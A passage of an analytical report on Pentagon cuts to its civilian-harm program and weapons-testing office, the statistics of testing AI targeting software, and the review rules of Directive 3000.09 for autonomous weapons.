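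In early 2025 Hegseth polled military commanders on three options for the program that works to prevent civilian harm: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the program. According to memos that ProPublica reviewed, nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification." Its leaders also argued that the program met Hegseth's own test by making their forces more lethal.

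The Army's leadership made the strongest argument for the cuts, calling the program redundant. The argument has some merit, because American forces already had lawyers, targeting rules and a duty to take precautions, and Central Command had issued its own civilian casualty policy in 2016. A 2021 evaluation by the inspector general found that Central Command had followed proper procedures before strikes. But the evaluation also found the command's casualty records so patchy that it could not show it was learning from its mistakes. The new program was supposed to fill the gap that the older arrangements had left in recording and investigating harm.

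### The database

The incident database was meant to give every command one standard way to report civilian harm and one place to keep the evidence. Analysts could have used it to look for patterns across wars, such as repeated strikes based on old imagery. The inspector general says the database was designed to help the Center fulfill three of its nine legal purposes.

The Army was due to deliver the database on 1 October 2025 and had completed three of five early versions when it stopped funding the work. User testing had found the system unusable, with serious problems in its interface and in how it handled data, so it might well have arrived late or worked badly. The Army didn't replace it, and the Center has since looked at whether other Pentagon software could do the job for now.

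### The people who were left

The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) gives the Center's own staffing figures. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) disclosed the report before the Pentagon published it. In January 2025 the Center had about 40 people, including contractors. By the end of September it had nine, of whom seven were civilians and two were members of the military. The annual report puts the reduction at about two thirds, but it is closer to four fifths. Two defense officials told The Intercept in July 2026 that the staff size had not changed.

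Central Command went from ten specialists to one, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads it. According to memos cited by ProPublica, the full team was 16 people and needed at least nine to function. ProPublica's sources said the whole program had shrunk from just under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, by the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026.

Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out, calls what remains "a shell on paper." But according to the annual report, in fiscal year 2025 the Center finished training 212 people, wrote ten guidance notes, ran a weeklong course for staff of assessment cells, and produced a classified study of lessons from the 2025 air campaign in Yemen. Some of this work came before the worst of the cuts, though, and Bryant's main complaint is that commanders no longer use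 what the Center produces. A serving defense official told The Intercept that the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen.

The shortage also affects people trying to report deaths. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, tried to send its evidence to Southern Command, which covers Latin America, but learned that the command had no way of accepting such reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the Center, whose remaining staff, according to The Intercept's sources, may not investigate major incidents.

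It is harder to show that the cuts caused civilian deaths. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. But the administration also widened the range of permitted targets, let lower-ranking officers authorize lethal force, and fought more. Any of these could have increased civilian deaths even with a full staff. One defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined the Center no matter how many people it had. If so, restoring the jobs would not be enough unless commanders also listened to the staff.

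### One investigation and three hundred incidents

On 14 May 2026, the day the inspector general's report came out, Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" in the Iran war. It concerned the strike on a school in Minab. By then Airwars had logged more than 300 incidents in Iran in which civilians were reported hurt or killed.

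Cooper counted formal investigations, which exist only once the military opens them. Airwars counted incidents for which it had found reports, and The Intercept gives its total for the whole conflict. Israel was bombing Iran too, so an unknown share of those incidents are not American. The munitions figure is also a poor denominator, because several bombs may hit one building. Cooper's figure therefore doesn't show that the military made one mistake in 13,629 attempts, or that the Pentagon missed 299 others.

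The two sides also use different evidence and definitions. Airwars depends heavily on what people publish, while the Pentagon has strike records and intelligence that outsiders never see. The Pentagon leaves out anyone it decides had lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. For example, its casualty report for 2025 lists no civilian deaths from American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. Those strikes killed more than 120 people that year, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), and the administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists."

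A command should still check reports of civilian harm. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about press reports that the war had damaged 22 schools and multiple hospitals, Cooper said there was "no way we can corroborate that." But an assessment cell exists to corroborate such reports, and the first step is only to compare them with the command's own strike records. Five days later Cooper told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend doing assessments. They had found that only the Minab school matched an American strike, Just Security reports.

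That could be true. A first review can be quick if the records show no American aircraft nearby, and perhaps Israel hit the other sites. But Central Command has not published the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff searched a wide enough area and a long enough period, as the instruction requires.

The Yemen campaign of spring 2025 is a better comparison because the military finished some assessments there. The Department of War accepts that three strikes killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Airwars found reports of at least 224 deaths across the whole campaign, so the official count is roughly two thirds of the outside one. Another 15 reports were still open as of February 2026. The methods differ, but when the military completes assessments, its count is at least of the same order of magnitude as the outside one. Much of the gap between the official and outside counts for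 Iran may therefore reflect assessments that have not yet been done.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) predicts that the casualty report for 2026 will show higher numbers. Those numbers will depend partly on how many cases the remaining staff can finish. An official quoted in The Intercept asked how Central Command would handle hundreds of cases from Iran "if their one civilian harm person still hasn't finished Yemen."

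### The Pentagon's replies

The Pentagon has not conceded that it is breaking the law. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Stars and Stripes that final decisions about the program were pending and that the Pentagon remained committed to "meeting all relevant statutory requirements." The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to write that offices "continue to meet statutory requirements."

The draft report had included a warning, attributed to the commands, that losing the program's money and staff would make civilian casualties and failed strikes more likely. Although the Joint Staff maintained that the Pentagon was obeying the law, it asked the inspector general to attribute this warning to the Joint Staff instead, without asking for it to be softened.

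Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, gave the fullest legal answer in a December 2025 memorandum. He wrote that the Pentagon had complied with the first law by naming a senior official, and with the second because the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for the compliance plan that the inspector general had recommended. He promised reviews of the Center by the end of January 2026 and of the wider policy by the end of the year.

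The inspector general rejected this reasoning, and the text of the laws supports the inspector general. The first law requires the official to develop a policy and oversee compliance with it, in addition to holding the title. The second assigns the Center specific work. The Center's own annual report claims progress in every area the law lists, but says that progress "stalled" under the two purposes that concern data.

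Critics have gone further than the inspector general. Just Security's article says that the evaluation found the Pentagon in violation of the law, and Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary the same thing on the day the report came out. The evaluation says only that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its policy and lacks some of the people and tools it needs to comply fully. Bryant considers the evaluation a whitewash. The previous inspector general had been fired, and critics question the independence of the successor, who has past ties to the Trump administration. Any such bias would presumably have favored Hegseth, which makes the evaluation's criticisms more credible.

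In May 2026, Hegseth offered a broader defense, telling Congress in testimony quoted by Airwars that no country "takes more measures" than the United States to minimize civilian casualties. Even if that is true, the inspector general was assessing whether the Pentagon had done what it promised, not how it compared with other countries.

### Whether AI can fill the gap

While the Center was losing staff, it was building tools that might let fewer people do more. It developed a layer of information about civilians for the Maven Smart System, so that officers planning strikes could see it on the same screen as their targets. One defense official told The Intercept that this protected civilians better. The approach is sensible because people in a hurry can easily ignore information in a separate file.

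The Center also developed an AI assistant. The Center gave AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, access to its collected guidance on civilian harm, and worked with a company to test a version inside Maven. According to the Department of War, the trial cut the time civil affairs staff took to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. Three Army corps then asked for improved versions.

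Cutting the time by 97 percent would reduce ten hours of work to 18 minutes. That could save lives if it let somebody check a neighborhood before a strike when nobody would otherwise have had time.

But the figure measures only speed. The annual report leaves out the original time, the number of cases, the error rate and whether anyone compared the assistant's answers with the truth. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but a clinic moved in two years ago. An assistant that checks the entry against equally old records could wrongly confirm it in seconds. Staff might then trust the entry more because it had been validated.

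The 97 percent figure from the exercise measures time saved in validating information about where civilians are, which happens before a strike. The Intercept described this as time taken to produce "civilian assessments," which might suggest that software can now investigate casualties. The figure doesn't cover assessing harm, which means finding out after a strike who died and whether an American weapon killed them.

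AI could plausibly help there too. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, concluded in a study commissioned by the Center that in a large war the military may have to estimate harm across whole areas because it could not examine every incident. The institute recommended using AI to analyze the data. Software could translate local news reports, spot duplicates and match claims to strike records far faster than one overworked officer. Even Central Command's full team of 16 would have struggled with hundreds of cases from Iran.

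Such software needs consistent records, but the Army stopped funding the system that was supposed to provide them. It also needs people who know the subject, such as the senior Army targeting technician who helped adapt the Center's civilian map for NATO allies. People still have to interview witnesses, decide which sources to believe and tell a commander that a strike looks like a bad idea. The annual report does not present the assistant as a substitute for any of these people, and nothing in the Scarlet Dragon result suggests that it could replace them.

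### Where the program stood in late 2026

The Pentagon may restore part of the program. ProPublica reports that in April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a memorandum proposing to restart it with 70 full-time staff. That is about 35 percent of the original staff, almost exactly the option most of the commanders had picked more than a year earlier. Regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army, which had wanted to be rid of it, to the Joint Staff, where it could work more easily with the Navy and Air Force.

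At the end of August the Pentagon was still only exploring partially restoring the program, according to Fadel (2026) in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. It does not appear to have announced a decision since. In September the United States sent no delegation when a civilian protection group it had helped found met at NATO headquarters, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

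Money is another obstacle. A 2024 staffing study estimated that carrying out the action plan would cost $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026 under the label "conflict operations analysis," but it is unclear whether the Pentagon spent it on preventing civilian harm. Just Security found that the 2027 request appears to contain no dedicated funding. To revive the program, Congress would have to add money or the Pentagon would have to take it from elsewhere.

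On 5 July, ten Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth a letter with 20 questions and asked for replies by 19 July (Crow and Warren, 2026). They asked how many people still worked on civilian harm, what had happened to the $11.6 million, and whether Central Command had a finished civilian harm policy when the Iran war began. They also asked why the Pentagon had denied the inspector general access to meetings and records, and when Colby would complete the review of the Center that was due in January. No reply appears to be public.

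*2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) notes that the Pentagon did release its casualty report for 2025 in late August. Colby's other review, of the policy itself, is due by 31 December 2026 and could matter more than the number of staff. Instruction 3000.17 requires commands to set up assessment cells before and during a conflict. A new version could require much less while still covering the topics that Congress listed, which would make the policy easier for the Pentagon to follow but less protective of civilians.

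## The cuts to the office that oversees weapons testing

The civilian harm specialists dealt with strikes just before or after they happened. The testing office (DOT&E) gets involved years earlier, while the Pentagon is still deciding whether to buy a weapon in large numbers.

Testers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps run most of the field trials of new weapons. The office's staff approve the test plans, observe trials and write their own reports for the defense secretary and Congress. They judge whether troops can complete their mission with a weapon, whether it is reliable and safe enough for regular use, whether it can survive an attack (including a cyberattack) and whether it does enough damage to its target.

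A company's own tests are narrower. Its engineers check that the product meets its specification, usually in conditions they have chosen, and they can stop to fix whatever goes wrong. In operational testing, the people using the weapon may be tired, wearing gloves and busy with other tasks. A soldier on a long patrol might get a headache from a night-vision display that an engineer found bright and sharp.

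Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that the services had tested poorly. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released in August.

Program managers have to deliver a weapon on time and within budget, so they have little reason to welcome a test that might show it doesn't work. Congress therefore put the testing office outside their control. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, and the director reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress.

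### Hegseth's order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with no more than one senior executive. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave managers seven days to notify the civilians who would lose their jobs. The contracts that supplied outside staff had to end in the same week. After 60 days the office could ask for contractors again, if the deputy defense secretary reviewed the request.

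Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons. Some of the office's work comes from Pentagon directives rather than statute. For example, a directive gives it responsibility for a group that develops the tools planners use to match weapons to targets. But Hegseth did not identify these functions, and the office still listed that group among its responsibilities in March 2026. The Pentagon has not published the review, but it has acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part.

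Hegseth also promised savings of more than $300 million a year. The order removed 96 authorized civilian jobs, each of which would have to cost over $3 million a year to account for that amount, so most of the savings must come from contractors and other activities. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who signed the August letter with her, were still asking who had produced the estimate.

Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the staff, which is about right if military staff are included. A defense official put the total before the order at 94, including 82 civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and Hegseth left room for 45. He cut a much larger share of the civilian jobs, well over half by either available count. The official's count was 82 working civilians, but the office had 126 authorized civilian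 positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon doesn't seem to have explained the difference.

Some of the jobs have come back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that the office had 30 civilian positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The cyber group had nine positions, one fewer than before the order, but the land warfare group, which had fallen from 19 to four, had recovered only to five. The office also abolished two units, one of which had handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

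The order also lowered the rank of the staff who deal with the military services. The deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equivalent to two-star generals. Non-supervisory staff then took on the deputies' roles alongside their own jobs. They may find it harder to tell a general that a favorite program is not ready. The current director told GAO that he was trying to make the deputy roles more senior, supervisory positions.

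The more immediate effect of ending the contracts was that the office's staff had trouble for about two months getting the Pentagon's raw test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses manages. They needed the old results more than usual because they were taking over programs from departed colleagues.

### The shorter list of weapons

GAO's figures show 173 programs on the office's oversight list in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024 and 266 in 2023. Toh and Ayoub published after that drop but write that the office "currently oversees 268 weapons systems," so their number probably comes from an older list.

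This does not mean that 92 weapons went untested, because some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled others, and the office had merged several entries. The office also decided that some programs no longer needed its oversight. For example, it dropped an Air Force hypersonic missile in July 2025 because the prototype program was over.

That month the office also stopped overseeing a chemical weapons detector, on the grounds that its development had stabilized. This decision is harder to defend, because the program had changed the detector's software to improve detection and reduce false alarms, and the military had not finished retesting it. The office acknowledged in its annual report that it could not evaluate the detector accurately until those retests were done.

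The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, used a slightly different starting point and counted 99 removals. These included operational testing of the Army's new rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Dropping this program is awkward because the failures of an earlier rifle were part of the reason Congress created the office.

Even with the shorter list, each person has more to do. The office had about two programs for every authorized civilian position before the order and nearly four by January 2026, and it had also lost contractors. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO they were covering more programs, including some in fields they did not know well. They identified electronic warfare as one gap, which matters for drones because jamming is one of the main ways to defeat them.

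These employees had just watched most of their colleagues leave, so they were not neutral. But GAO also examined the staffing data and concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a serious hidden fault because of the cuts. Such a fault would be hard to find so soon, because if nobody tested for it, it may stay hidden until someone uses the weapon in combat.

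The office also oversees only some of the programs in the Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that lets programs skip many of the usual steps. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. That count is from a single date, so it doesn't show whether the cuts reduced coverage. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its coverage of these programs. The office's staff worried that the military services could use the fast track to avoid operational testing. The law doesn't explicitly give the office oversight of these programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

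### What the office reported next

Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth appointed to run the office, published its annual report in March 2026. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office was able to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four fully effective. It also rated only three of 13 systems suitable for regular use. Over the previous nine years, it had rated 53 percent of systems effective and 48 percent suitable.

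Weapons have not necessarily become worse. If the true share of effective systems were still 53 percent, a year with four or fewer effective systems out of 11 would occur by chance about one time in five. Half of the 12 systems assessed for survivability passed, compared with 30 percent in earlier years.

The report also cannot show the effect of the cuts, because it covers October 2024 to September 2025 and the office had its old staff for nearly eight of those months. The office considered 16 of 26 trials adequate, a share similar to earlier years. The report for fiscal year 2026 will be the first to cover a full year after the order.

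In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, the office had too little data from early trials or early fielding to reach a full verdict. It also found some testing inadequate because the services had sent equipment to troops before any operational test. Both problems could become more common if the Pentagon buys faster.

Quade supports Hegseth's changes to procurement and wrote of "resetting priorities." But the report also calls for skills and equipment that the military lacks for testing AI, including more expertise in software integration and data analysis, better simulated ranges for autonomous systems, and ranges where testers can safely operate many uncrewed vehicles at once. The office also plans to study the makeup of the Pentagon's whole testing workforce, which an organization would normally do before dismissing people. The study is meant to show the effect of the recent cuts and find gaps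 in expertise in high-priority kinds of warfare and emerging technology, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's report.

The Pentagon's weapons testers were short of AI expertise before Hegseth ordered the cuts. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported in January 2025 that they lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI. The office had only begun to work out how to test AI. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024 lists a manual the office had prepared on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

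On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture," according to POGO. The reports were unclassified, and anyone who knew their addresses could still open them on 17 August, so it is unclear what the removal protected. POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires an annual report that can be distributed without restrictions, and the other requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Warren and Norcross demanded an explanation, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

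The current list of programs the office oversees is also behind a login that requires a government identity card, so researchers may no longer be able to find out whether a particular AI system is on it.

### Why AI takes more testing

Image recognition can get much worse when the weather, the light or the camera angle changes, while armor stays about as thick in any weather. The software's maker may also update it every few weeks, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. The Pentagon's own *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

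The work of testing adds up quickly. Suppose testers want to show that a program for recognizing rocket launchers is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Even if it gets every vehicle they show it right, they have to decide how many correct answers are enough.

A program that fails 1 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 trials, that is about 37 percent. The chance first falls below 5 percent at 299 trials, so testers who see no failures in 299 trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, they would need 2,995 trials without a failure.

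If the program fails once, testers need more trials, 473 in total, to make the same claim about 1 percent.

These numbers apply to one set of conditions. If the military expects to use the program in clear daylight, at night, in snow and in dust, and wants the same assurance for each, testers need four sets of trials, or 1,196 trials for the 1 percent standard and 11,980 for the 0.1 percent standard. If they instead divided 299 trials among the four conditions, each would get about 75, and 75 trials in snow without a failure would show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 4 percent.

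The trials also have to be independent. A drone that films one truck for ten seconds may produce 300 images, all in the same light. If the program recognizes the truck in the first image, it will probably recognize it in the rest, so testers would learn little more from all 300 than from one.

The acceptable error rate depends on what the system does. A rate of 1 percent might be fine for software that suggests where an analyst should look next, but far too high for a drone that attacks without human approval. Directive 3000.09 requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" but sets no numerical threshold.

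Some of this testing is cheap. Once testers have a good collection of labeled images, a computer can run thousands of trials overnight and repeat them after every update. Collecting the images costs much more, since someone has to put the right vehicles in the snow and film them from the right height. The testers also have to keep the images away from the developer, or the program may learn the answers.

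Simulation can help with testing in rare conditions. DOT&E wants more of it but insists that testers keep checking the simulations against physical trials. For example, simulated snow might be too uniform and make the software look better than it is.

Computer tests cannot replace trials with people. In an operational test of a targeting support system, officers have to decide whether to believe the system, and they may behave differently if they have seen the same trucks before. The office plans to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, which often can be measured only through surveys. Trials with people matter most for studying automation bias, because a program that is right 95 percent of the time can still be dangerous if its users stop checking for errors.

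Foundation models make the problem larger because they do many jobs. A model that translates intercepted messages well may be poor at ranking targets, so testers need separate trials for each job. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works for models that keep changing. If each of the 1,196 trials needed troops in the field, testers would have to complete about 40 a day to meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for putting new models into use.

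Repeating every trial after every update would be unreasonable. Testers could rerun the automated trials each time and send troops back into the field only for larger changes or when the automated results get worse. But someone who understands both the software and the mission has to decide which changes are large enough, and the office has lost many of the people who could do this.

### What the accuracy tests found

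High error rates are much easier to detect than low ones. If a program is wrong 40 percent of the time, there is a better than 99 percent chance that it will make at least one mistake in ten independent trials. The best-known failures of military image recognition involve error rates this high.

Toh and Ayoub cite two cases in which target recognition systems performed poorly. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy in identifying tanks fell from about 60 percent to 30 percent in snow. In Air Force testing in 2021, another system detected missile threats correctly only 25 percent of the time. Its developers had trained it on footage from one angle, but the sensor in the test viewed targets from a different angle.

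Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so the best current software probably misses fewer tanks on a clear day. But there are no newer public figures, so outsiders know less about the versions the military uses most than about older ones.

The published figures also don't show how often the software mistook something else for a tank or missile, which is the error that matters most for civilians. They show only how often it recognized a real one. A program could find every tank by labeling nearly every large vehicle as one. It would have a better detection rate than a program that missed half the tanks but never mistook a bus for one, and it would be much more dangerous in a city.

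A useful report would therefore give both error rates for each condition and each version of the software. It would also show how well officers did with and without the software's help. Soldiers beat the software in 2024, but a soldier working with mediocre software might do better than either alone, or worse if the soldier trusts it too much.

### The drone boats

The Navy had trouble coordinating and maneuvering a group of drone boats during an exercise off California and halted operations for safety. The boats came from BlackSea Technologies and ran on Lattice, Anduril's software for controlling autonomous machines. The incident exposed problems integrating the two companies' software, which Anduril said it later fixed.

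Toh and Ayoub rightly treat this as a warning, but it is also an example of testing that worked. The fault appeared in an exercise rather than in combat, and the companies had a chance to correct it. Each company could have tested its own product thoroughly and still missed the fault, because it appeared only when the two products worked together. The government therefore has a good reason to test the whole system and not rely on each supplier's results.

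Anduril's drones also crashed in separate Army and Air Force tests. The company responded by stressing the value of testing that finds problems "in controlled settings rather than in the field," and its critics agree on that value. Hegseth is right that organizations learn from failure, and a company that never crashes a prototype is probably not testing it very hard. But the military has to keep looking for failures after the prototype stage, when it has committed more money and people are less keen to hear about them.

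### The Army's headset

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, was a more expensive failure. It was supposed to give soldiers night vision, maps and information about nearby threats on a display in front of their eyes. The Army spent nearly $2 billion on it and ended up with almost 10,000 headsets in storage, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026). That is about $200,000 per headset, including development.

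In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that program officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the headset. That October the testing office, DOT&E, reported on a demonstration of version 1.0 but could not say whether the headset was effective, because the units tested did not represent the ones the Army would produce. In 2023, Representative Robert Wittman said at a hearing that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment after using it.

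The Army produced version 1.1 anyway and never put it through operational testing. Version 1.2 was due for an operational assessment in April 2025. The Army canceled the assessment that month, when Anduril took over the contract from Microsoft and the Army decided not to field any version, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. An Army evaluation had found the headsets hard to wear and no better than the equipment soldiers already had.

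GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, faulted the program for starting production with little evidence from realistic trials and for failing to use soldiers' complaints to improve later versions, Army Times reports. Soldiers had complained about poor performance in low light and extra weight on their helmets, and version 1.2 did not adequately fix either problem.

This case supports Toh and Ayoub's argument that skipping tests can waste a lot of money, but it also shows the limits of the office they want to protect. The office had its full staff for nearly all of this period, and the Army still bought thousands of headsets that nobody had properly tested. Soldiers and auditors found the main problems in time, and the Army did not act on them. Rehiring the office's staff would help find problems that nobody has noticed, but it would not by itself make a service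 act on the problems reported to it.

### The complaint that testing is slow

Hegseth argued for accepting less testing in a November 2025 speech. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times. He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed or imperfect purchases so that troops get new weapons sooner. This makes sense when troops would otherwise have no weapon. However, operational testing is the main way to find out whether a weapon will fail in combat, so cutting it can increase the operational risk that Hegseth wants to reduce.

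Pentagon programs are slow. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. In 2019, the average for 82 programs was ten years. GAO considers testing one cause of the slow pace.

The testing process also duplicates work. A company tests its product, government engineers test it again during development, and the service's operational testers run their own trials under the office's supervision. Each group may collect similar data and keep it where the others cannot easily use it. Quade wants the groups to share data from a program's whole life, including the company's own trials. This could save months. It would also make the office more dependent on evidence from people who want the weapon to pass, so the office would need staff who can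 tell when that evidence is weak.

Warren and Norcross write that the services are reducing their own testing capacity too. This weakens Hegseth's argument about redundancy, because it suggests that the services' testers aren't taking over the office's work. Even if they were, they would still belong to the service that wants the weapon, which is why Congress wanted a separate office.

GAO's December 2025 report offered a way to make testing faster without doing less of it. Its auditors compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies and concentrated on four:

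- **Involve testers early.** Testers who help plan a program can point out a requirement that nobody could measure, or a missing right to data, before the Pentagon signs a contract.
- **Test in short cycles.** Developers try a small change, fix what fails and try again. A fault costs less to fix before the factory has made 10,000 copies.
- **Use digital models.** A digital twin is a computer model of a particular system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. A digital thread connects the records of its design, testing and use. Together they can reduce the number of physical trials.
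- **Keep asking users.** Soldiers try each version, and the developers have to respond to their complaints.

GAO found that the policies for the Pentagon's main buying routes largely failed to reflect these practices. It made 13 recommendations and reported that the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejection came from the Navy and concerned formal agreements on how to collect user feedback.

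The Air Force's new air defense software shows how this can work. It combines information about the airspace over the United States and Canada into one picture and offers automated help with decisions. It belongs to a larger program that Toh and Ayoub cite as an example of a major weapon system that uses AI extensively. The Air Force has tested new releases about every three months since June 2023. Its operational testers watched the first eight rounds, which were developmental tests, and ran a formal operational assessment of the ninth in September 2025.

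This assessment took place about a year late. The Air Force had postponed it because the software was not mature enough, but anyone who looked only at the schedule might have blamed testing for the delay.

Kane and Chaudhry make a related argument about AI models. If the Pentagon rushes a model's evaluation to meet a 30-day deadline, operators will discover the faults themselves, stop trusting the model, and work around it. The Pentagon would then meet the deadline but get little use from the model.

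GAO's approach requires testers to join a program early, attend frequent trials and read every batch of soldiers' complaints. They cannot do this if each of them covers twice as many programs as before. Warren and Norcross wrote that by 12 August 2026 the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations.

The replacement for the Army's headset will be an early test of these ideas. Anduril received $159 million for the first prototypes and plans to have Army brigades try the headset continuously. GAO says this is in line with good practice. The Army planned to put the replacement on the same fast track as version 1.2, and its design will draw on about 400 of the version 1.2 headsets. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* suggests that Congress may want to see the results of soldiers'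 trials, or require them, because soldiers might otherwise get another headset they do not want to wear.

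## The Pentagon's own rules for autonomous weapons and AI

The testing office judges autonomous weapons partly by the standards in Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set President Biden's 2024 rules for AI in military and intelligence work.

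The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest public text and presumably still applies, although NSM-25 no longer does.

Trump's order reveals little about the new directive's contents. It requires Hegseth to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and to review the directive every year. It neither protects nor abolishes senior review. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a hurried rewrite would pose to American and allied troops. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment.

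The 2012 version lasted ten years, so an annual review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would also give officials a yearly chance to loosen them.

### Which weapons need senior review

The full text of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons from design through use, whether or not they are lethal. It does not apply to cyberweapons, mines, unarmed drones or unguided bombs. Every autonomous weapon it covers needs senior review, with these exceptions:

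- **Defense of bases and crewed vehicles.** The weapon may respond to sudden or massed attacks if an operator can stop it and it targets only equipment, not people.
- **Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.** An operator must again be able to stop the weapon, and it may target only equipment.
- **Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment.** A jammer that disables a drone's radio would be an example.

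Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, as long as they have no autonomous mode. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator has chosen the target. A missile still counts if the operator selects a particular formation of tanks and the missile selects which one to hit. But if the operator chooses only a model of tank and sends the missile to find any tank of that model in a valley, it is working as an autonomous weapon.

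The radar-hunting drone described earlier would need senior review because it has an autonomous mode, even if its crews always left that mode off.

Emil Michael's two examples of sensible autonomy would probably not need senior review. A laser that protects a base from drones is exempt if an operator can shut it off, and so is an interceptor that protects a base or ship from a hypersonic missile. His examples are good arguments for autonomy, but they don't show that senior review delays the weapons the military needs most urgently.

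The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, and it does not explicitly rule out targeting equipment with people inside. A robot boat might therefore fire on an approaching vessel that turned out to be a fishing boat with a crew of six, without any top Pentagon official having been required to approve the weapon.

Weapons exempt from senior review still need realistic testing and a legal review. The Pentagon's acquisition chief must also ensure that programs record why they consider a weapon exempt. The directive does not require anyone to publish those records.

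### What the reviewers check

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The policy chief, currently Elbridge Colby, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. Michael, as technology chief, joins them for the first, and the acquisition chief joins them for the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them.

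| Subject | Before development | Before troops receive the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | The weapon, training and doctrine have been shown to allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or asks an operator | Not listed separately |
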